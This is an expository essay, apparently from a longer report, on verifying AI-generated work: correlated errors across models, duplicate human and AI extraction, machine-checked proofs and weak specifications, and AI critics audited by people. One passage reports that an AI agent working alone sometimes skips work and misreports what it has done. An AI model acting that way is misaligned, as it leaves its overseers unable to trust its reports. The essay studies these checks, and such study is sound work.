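Software engineers proposed a similar method, N-version programming, in the 1970s. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all on each input and takes the majority answer. If the programs failed independently, adding versions would quickly make system failures very rare.

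In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

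In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed a 200-case entrance test, and 27 of those made no errors on the million test cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

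Most of these failures came from the same mistake. Two requirements ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, so changing the agent or language was not enough to remove it.

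Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. Groups that failed at all failed on about 416 cases on average, very close to the maximum. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the individual errors and left the shared one.

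Comparing the programs and asking a person to settle the differences should work better than voting. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 cases, mostly the same ones. If all 18 contain the same mistake, a random group of three will include at least two of them 31% of the time, and the vote will produce the wrong answer. That is almost exactly the share of groups that failed. All three programs will contain the mistake only 5% of the time. In the rest of the groups where voting fails, the third program is correct and disagrees with the other two, so a person who investigates can find the mistake.

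In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied more varied tasks, using programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests. On average, a program had an 88% chance of being fully correct, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

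Changing the prompt hardly affected which tests the programs failed, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The study used several older and smaller models and excluded problems that nearly all or very few programs solved, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. But the results suggest that running one model twice with different wording is a poor substitute for having a second worker do the task.

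### Language models that make the same mistakes

Tests with other kinds of questions also find many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer errors, but comparing the answers of two such models may catch a smaller share of them.

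*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, though that range comes from other research. If the figures are comparable, comparing two people's forecasts is a much better check than comparing two models' forecasts.

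*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much information a majority vote can discard. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If a lawyer had correctly settled every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% of the answers could have been wrong, though the lawyer might have had a great many questions to examine.

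Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula for two checkers who judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If the checkers accept 10% and 5% of false claims and err independently, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the correlation is 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, which is half of the better checker's errors. The overlap can't exceed 5%, which it reaches when the weaker checker repeats all of the better one's errors. For two equally accurate workers who seldom err, *ρ* is roughly the share of each worker's errors that the other also makes, like *r* in the earlier calculation.

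People often recommend pairing models from different families, meaning different developers or lines of development. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families reduced the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A different model helps less if it is also less accurate, and each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation.

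They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, and the contradictions reveal the shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. A model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so this method will catch few of its errors.

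Most of these tests offered only a few possible answers, so errors were more likely to match by chance than in a field that accepts any number. But errors in a table are seldom random. A model that misreports a sample size of 148 will probably report another number from the paper, such as the 184 people screened, and a second model could easily do the same.

### A person and a machine as the two workers

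A person and a machine should share fewer errors than two similar machines, since they usually go wrong for different reasons. In a Brazilian study of human papillomavirus, health workers typed in the answers from paper questionnaires, and a technical team scanned the same forms. A computer compared the results, and disagreements were resolved by checking the paper form. *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* reports that 2.67% of the answers differed at the first comparison, when the study had reached 10% of its sample. As with two typists, this figure excludes cases where the person and the scanner made the same error.

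For the review of 40 papers, the AI system and a person would each fill in the table independently, and a third person would settle the differences. Suppose the AI gets 30 of the 1,000 fields wrong and the person gets 66 wrong, the latter being the pooled error rate for abstraction from medical records. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that they make the same error in five fields and never make different errors in the same field. The computer then lists 25 + 61 = 86 mismatches. If the third person settles 95% of them correctly, about four errors remain, plus the five shared ones.

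In this example, the person makes twice as many errors as the AI but still helps catch 25 of the AI's 30 errors. Nine errors remain, half as many as a reader would leave at the 39% detection rate for errors of meaning, but more than the six left by a checker who finds 80%. Whether duplicate extraction is better than a good check against the source therefore depends on how many errors the two workers share and how well the third person resolves their disagreements.

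The second worker needs some skill at the task. The people in Xu and colleagues' study, who had no special expertise, could have corrected few of the AI's errors. The second worker also has to finish each paper before seeing the AI's answers. Someone who starts from the AI's table is reviewing it, and may accept a plausible wrong value that they would not have written themselves.

It also seems wise to show the adjudicator both values next to the source passage without saying which came from the AI, so that trust in either worker doesn't determine the choice. The adjudicator should also be able to choose "neither." If two workers enter 184 and 143 for a trial that enrolled 148, an adjudicator who has to pick one of those values will leave an error.

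### What a computer can compare

Doing the work twice and comparing the results is easiest when the output consists of fields with fixed formats, such as dates, doses and yes-or-no answers. Even then, the computer comparing them needs rules for what counts as a difference. Vlaminck and colleagues ignored differences in spelling and cell format. A table of drug doses would need a rule that 0.5 g and 500 mg are the same.

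Measurements need a tolerance as well, because two careful people won't count the same number of eggs on a slide. The World Health Organization advises rechecking a slide if two counts differ by more than 10% and by more than four eggs. Researchers at a Swiss institute found this too strict. Under their rules, which the worm trials followed, a third person examines the slide if only one of the first two found any eggs of a given species. A third person also examines it if the counts differ by more than ten eggs on a slide with up to 100, or by more than 20% on a slide with more. If the disagreement is over the size of the count, the trial keeps whichever of the first two counts is closer to the third. A looser tolerance would save work but let more errors through.

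A computer can also compare what two programs do, even if their code looks different, by running both on the same inputs. This works only if each input has one right output, so Nogueira and colleagues left out six problems that allowed several right outputs. Ron and colleagues found a subtler difficulty in the missile specification, which doesn't make clear how to measure certain angles. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers when an angle was extremely close to the limit. Such a mismatch is useful because it shows that the instructions need correcting. Likewise, if two workers keep disagreeing about sample sizes, the team may need to specify whether it wants the number of patients enrolled or the number analyzed.

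Essays are much harder to compare. Two good summaries of the same 40 papers will differ in nearly every sentence, and few of the differences will be errors. A language model could look for contradictions between them, but it might miss some or report false ones. A team can instead have both workers fill in a short form with the main points of their summaries: which trials they included, the size of each effect and whether each conclusion favors the higher dose. A computer can compare the entries, and where they differ, a person can read the relevant parts of the summaries.

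Some disagreements can't be settled by checking a source. Two reviewers may disagree, without either being wrong, about whether a trial's flaws are serious enough to exclude it. As Garza and colleagues point out, without a trusted standard, researchers can measure only how often people agree, which may differ substantially from how often they are right. In such cases, the mismatch rate doesn't measure the error rate, though a third opinion or a discussion can still improve the decision.

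Both workers also rely on the form's designer to include the right fields. If the form has no field for side effects, both will leave them out, and the computer will not detect the omission.

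## The case for machine-checked work and a specification that people read

Comparing two versions of the same work doesn't reveal a mistake that both workers made. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on a second worker. It can check millions of steps without losing accuracy. Supporters of machine-checked work want programs to check all the steps, so that people only have to read a short statement of the result.

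Until recently, writing proofs that computers can check took too much labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI systems have greatly reduced this labor. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

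### Tests, certificates and formal proofs

The simplest machine-checked artifact is a test, which pairs an input with the output it should produce. Suppose an AI system writes a program to find the largest number in a list and proposes two tests: [5, 3, 7] should give 7, and [4] should give 4. A person can approve both without reading any code, and a computer then runs them. But a program that returns the last number would pass both. A third test, in which [7, 3, 5] should give 7, would catch this error.

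Approving tests can help people judge code. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues had an AI model propose tests, which users approved or rejected to show what they wanted. The 15 programmers in their study were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly when they worked this way, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

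A certificate is a short record that makes a hard answer easy to confirm. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, use the example of a Pratt certificate, which shows that a number is prime. For 31, the certificate consists of the prime factors of 30, which are 2, 3 and 5, and a number called a witness, such as 3. The checker calculates four remainders after division by 31:

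| Power of 3 | Remainder | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 3³⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| 3¹⁵ (30 ÷ 2) | 30 | Anything but 1 |
| 3¹⁰ (30 ÷ 3) | 25 | Anything but 1 |
| 3⁶ (30 ÷ 5) | 16 | Anything but 1 |

If any power of 3 below the 30th left a remainder of 1, at least one of the last three rows would also show a 1. The first 30 powers therefore leave 30 different remainders, which must be the numbers 1 to 30. None of these remainders can share a factor with 31, so 31 is prime.

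Testing 31 by division is easier, but certificates save a lot of work on larger numbers. In Bowers and Ludäscher's example, a user asks an AI system whether 474,397,531 is prime, and the system first tries every divisor up to about 21,781. Checking the certificate requires only five remainders, because 474,397,530 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. Anyone can calculate them with a few lines of code, without trusting the system that found the certificate.

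The user then asks why a valid certificate proves that a number is prime. The system explains the number theory in words, then writes a formal proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, so it could show that a program returns the largest number of every list, including untested ones.

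### What a person still has to read

The kernel's verdict removes the need to trust the AI model, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten proofs that OpenAI released in the summer, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily the two can differ:

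∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

To notice this, the reader has to know how Lean defines ℕ. People therefore have to read every definition that a statement uses, unless it comes from a library they already trust, such as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. This can be a lot of reading. The AI company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement takes a few lines, but Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that it depends on, all in an AI-written library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have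 carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But this only protects against errors that make the statement false. If an error makes the statement easier to prove, the proof will still go through.

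The third thing to read is the list of axioms, the statements a proof may use without proving them. This matters because a proof that assumes its own conclusion is valid but worthless. For OpenAI's ten proofs, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an index that names each of the twelve main results, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. A reader checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

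Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the outside world, which the kernel can't test. A proof that a pump never gives more than the maximum dose might assume that the pump's flow sensor is accurate and that the processor behaves as its manual describes.

Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker itself can also be wrong. Developers found a bug in Lean's kernel in 2026, so it makes sense to check important proofs with a second, independently written kernel.

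### A valid proof of too little

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how a valid proof can establish less than intended, using the example of a program meant to find the largest number in a list. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can state a postcondition, which must be true whenever the program finishes. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove it. The postcondition in the example is named "MaxCorrect" but only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, so the proof is valid even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7].

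A stricter postcondition might require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, but a program that returns the largest number plus 1 would still pass.

| What the postcondition requires | A program that satisfies it | Result for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Return the largest number plus 1 | 8 |
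| The result is also in the list | Return the largest number | 7 |

Only the last version rules out every wrong answer. It also shows that the task needs one more condition, because an empty list has no largest number. Besides allowing some wrong answers, the first version rejects the right answer for a list of negative numbers.

A reader can look for these gaps by trying to think of a wrong answer that the postcondition would allow. A computer can help by running the postcondition on outputs known to be wrong. If the postcondition accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7], the specification is too weak, even if the program has been proved to meet it.

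Some programs pass the verifier without a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs and ran it ten times on each of 164 short coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one tied to a separately defined specification. Dafny still checked other things, such as whether the programs would eventually stop. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model may have copied its format.

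Their own system requires each program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the translation between programming languages or in the tests could explain some of the failures. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests on the second set, only 535 (41%) passed a further group of checks, which included running the postconditions on wrong outputs.

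### How often formal statements miss the meaning

Even careful experts make mistakes when they translate mathematics into a formal language. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team wrote formal statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand, reviewed them, and then asked AI models to look for mismatches with the original papers. The models found mistakes in 11 of the statements (22%), which the team confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases the formal version matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

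Human reviewers missed the 11 mistakes, but we can't calculate their detection rate without knowing how many they caught. The same paper reports 511 corrections to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements. Some statements may have needed several corrections, so the share found to be wrong may be less than 14%.

Error rates for AI translations are harder to estimate, and they evidently depend a good deal on who decides what counts as faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) had people examine 74 translations that Lean accepted as well-formed but an automatic criterion had rejected as unfaithful. A majority of reviewers agreed with the rejection in 58 cases (78%) and considered the other 16 faithful. Because the sample contains only rejected translations, the 78% is not an estimate of how often AI translations are wrong. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research,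 describes a test in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of programming problems, though a stricter scoring method accepted only 81.3%.

In *M2F* (2026), a human expert compared every formal theorem used from a set of textbooks with the original text and required no changes. The AI translations may have been excellent, or the expert may have missed some errors. None of these studies planted errors in formal statements and measured what share of them people found, so nobody knows the detection rate. Ordinary readers often overlook missing words and premises, so a missing condition in a formal statement is probably easy to overlook too.

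A better display might help. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes economics papers, puts the paper's statement next to the Lean statement and adds a translation from Lean back into ordinary mathematical notation. The AI model that writes this translation isn't given the paper, so it can't silently repair the Lean version to match the paper. A person records whether the statements agree, and the project stores a digital fingerprint of the approved version to reveal any later change. Mismatches have still been the most common problem. Some are subtle, such as a Lean theorem that assumes something the paper proves.

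An automatic audit can also direct people to doubtful statements. The audit in *Fyan* (2026) breaks each statement into parts and compares them with the source. In a test on 300 pairs, half of which experts had labeled unfaithful, it wrongly flagged 39 of the 150 faithful ones (26%). It also cost about 20 times as much as asking a model for a verdict. The developers accept extra false alarms because a missed mismatch affects everything built on the statement, while a false alarm only leads to another round of repairs.

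### Machine-checked work in 2026

The largest software example comes from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Testing covers only the inputs that were tried, whereas Claude's proofs show that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs.

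According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover only the code reached through 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. They also assume a simplified model of Linux and of one type of processor, with fixed memory and only one task running at a time. Even within those limits, a library could still return a wrong answer if no assertion rules it out. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) puts the project's output at a billion lines of Rocq. Nobody can read that much, but a security engineer can read the definition of a normal exit and the description of the modeled computer.

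In mathematics, formal proofs catch mistakes that people miss, but they don't always cover a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code. Mathematicians have since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker would catch. But according to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that the proof of the conjecture had been machine-checked.

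The same month, OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson recounts that the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. Lean's kernel can confirm that such a construction works, but it takes an expert to recognize that it is new and might be useful elsewhere.

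OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, received the most formal outside review. A committee of five experts spent part of November checking whether its definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The members also found that the work didn't properly credit earlier research, another problem a proof checker can't detect.

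Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song took a different approach in a November paper. It presents a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. This takes far more expert time than reading a theorem statement, and people can miss errors, but it gives other researchers an argument they can understand and build on. The two methods can be combined, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice.

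### Checking equations as the model writes them

Machine checking can be useful without a full formal proof. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks equations while a language model is still solving a problem. It finds each completed equation in the model's text, substitutes numbers for any variables, and calculates both sides. If they differ, it stops the model, deletes whatever came after the faulty step, and adds a note that the step is wrong, with the two values. The model then tries the step again. A check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and doesn't require a second AI model.

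The researchers tested three fairly small models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on answers with a detected error and barely changed on the rest, which suggests that the corrections themselves caused the gain.

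The program checks each equation in isolation, so it can't detect whether the model misread the problem or chose the wrong strategy. It also compares the two sides of an equation at only a few sampled numbers, so they could still differ at others. The experiment measured the models' accuracy, not how well people check the results. But once the program has checked the algebra, a person can focus on whether the equations describe the right problem.

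### Work without a formal specification

The main objection to machine-checked work is that most work has no formal specification. Wayne (2026) teaches and promotes TLA+, a language for describing how systems with many simultaneous parts behave, but warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people need a property to check before they can verify anything. It is easy to specify that two traffic lights must never be green together, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary of 40 papers, or of a medical report that includes everything a doctor needs.

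Specifications can also grow too long to be much use to readers. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Reading that code at the recommended inspection speed of 100 lines an hour would take more than 100 hours. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the Yang–Mills review supports it.

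The usual reply is that a specification doesn't have to cover everything. The no-crash proofs cover little of what the 123 libraries are meant to do, but they rule out a whole class of security flaws at the entry points they apply to. Each property is also much shorter than a full specification of its library would be.

Partial rules can also help with the 1,000-field table. A program can check that the groups in each trial add up to its sample size, that no trial analyzed more patients than it enrolled, and that every quoted passage appears word for word in the paper. If the AI system records a sample size of 184 but lists two groups of 74 patients each, the first rule exposes the error because the groups add up to 148. This check requires no medical knowledge, and the program applies it to all 40 papers at once.

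Suppose rules like these catch 12 of the 30 wrong fields. A person who finds 80% of the remaining 18 will leave about four errors, compared with six without the rules. The benefit will be smaller if the rules mostly catch errors that the person would have found anyway. A drug's effect copied from the wrong group of patients could still satisfy every rule, and a green "verified" label could make readers stop looking for such errors. The system should therefore list the rules beside the table, with a note such as "group sizes checked, choice of patient group not checked" to show readers where to look.

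## The case for AI checkers with people auditing a sample

A fixed rule can test whether the groups in a trial add up to its sample size, but it can't tell that a reported drug effect was taken from the wrong group. An AI model can read the paper and look for that mistake. Supporters of AI checkers want to leave most checking to models, because they think AI already checks many tasks better than ordinary human checkers do. People would decide the few cases that the AI checker is unsure about, and audit a random sample of the rest.

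One argument for AI checkers is that human attention is limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". Another is that evidence of an error is often available but unused. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model study the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An independent AI judge that read the record might have caught many of these errors, although nobody tested that.

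### How the pipeline works

For the 1,000-field table, an AI critic compares each field with its source paper and returns a verdict, a reason and a confidence score. Software accepts the fields that the critic marks correct with high confidence and sends the rest to a person. Someone also checks a random sample of the accepted fields against the papers.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a formula for how much work a screening step passes on:

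share sent for review = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share correct × false alarm rate)

Suppose the critic flags 90% of the 30 wrong fields and 5% of the 970 correct ones (both rates are invented). A person then reviews 27 + 49 = 76 fields instead of 1,000. The other three errors are among the 924 fields the critic accepts, which a person sees only if the audit samples them.

If a person audits 100 of the 924 fields, the sample has only about a 29% chance of including any of the three errors. The audit's main purpose is to measure how often the critic wrongly accepts a field, so that the team can decide whether to trust the fields it didn't audit.

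The team also has to decide how confident the AI judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), developers use human-labeled examples to choose a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a set limit, such as 5%. When the judge's confidence is below the threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and if that doesn't help, it flags the item for a person. The limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole, so the errors could still be concentrated in one kind of item. Staying below the limit also depends on new items resembling the labeled ones.

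*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar division of labor in a project that translates mathematics into formal language. AI auditors follow the same guidelines as the human reviewers, fix simple problems and leave the hard ones to experts. Any statement they edit must pass the verification check again. The developers still want people involved at every stage, because an agent working alone sometimes skips work and misreports what it has done.

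### From critique models to routine code review

In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained language models to criticize summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice more flaws. In 2024, the company introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Both projects aimed to help people who still judged each output themselves.

AI reviewers have since become part of ordinary software development. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argued that AI systems would soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that OpenAI's AI reviewer checked every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole codebase instead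 of only the changed lines.

Positive reactions don't show what share of the bugs the reviewer found, since developers can't react to a bug that neither they nor the reviewer noticed. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. Trębacz warned that developers could come to rely too much on the reviewer.

### How many errors AI checkers find

The results of planted-error tests depend heavily on the model. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine learning manuscripts and verified that a reader could detect each one, usually because it contradicted another part of the manuscript. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When prompted to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures, they found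 22.2%.

With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the places where Alharbi had reversed the direction of an effect. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Both models are open-weight and well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the study is better evidence that some AI reviewers are very poor than that AI reviewers are very poor in general.

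Stronger systems do much better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested 12 systems on 357 errors planted in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers. The two best were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with long instructions, and Skepthical. Skepthical combines several models, runs code to check numbers, and has to retrieve the papers that important citations refer to.

| Planted error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
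|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

With a one-sentence prompt, detection rates on the astrophysics papers ranged from 60.5% for GPT-5.5 to 11.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Longer instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. Opening the source matters when checking citations. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, had permission to download the cited astrophysics papers but never did, and it found at most 27% of the citation errors in that field. The systems differed less on the machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

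False alarms also varied by subject. On papers without planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. But among complaints about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. These figures are shares of complaints, not of correct items, so they can't be compared directly with the false alarm rates of human checkers. AI models also did most of the scoring, and a person checked the scores for only one paper.

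Several AI systems together can find more errors than one. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors. However, a team that combines the systems' complaints also gets the false alarms from every system.

In one test, splitting the check into small questions caught more wrong answers, but this may be mainly because it made the checker more likely to reject any answer. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, built a checker that turns an AI agent's answer into questions such as "Does source X state claim Y?" and looks up the answers. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, it rejected 71% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for a checker that judged each answer as a whole. The published percentages match a test with 42 wrong answers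 and 48 correct ones. If that was the test, the share of correct answers rejected also rose, from 6% to 21%, and sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a checker tells wrong answers from correct ones, was about 1.4 with splitting and 1.5 without it.

None of these tests measured how many of the same errors people would have found. The best direct comparison is in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised.

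That supports the claim that AI can be a better critic than a human expert, with some reservations. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated humans. The AI reviewers were also limited to five points per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine, so the humans may have included more trivial points. The study rated only the points that reviewers raised, so it doesn't show what share of a paper's errors they found.

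Human verdicts are an imperfect standard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a comparison in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check resolved the disagreements and found errors on both sides.

### Concrete criteria and research judgment

AI judges can match people on narrow questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, two people separately judged whether AI responses met 852 concrete criteria. They agreed with each other 89.6% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with one of them 89.9% of the time on average.

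Broader judgments are harder for AI checkers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two research proposals about AI safety, using 92 pairs labeled by experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

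With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. Baig and colleagues report that reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

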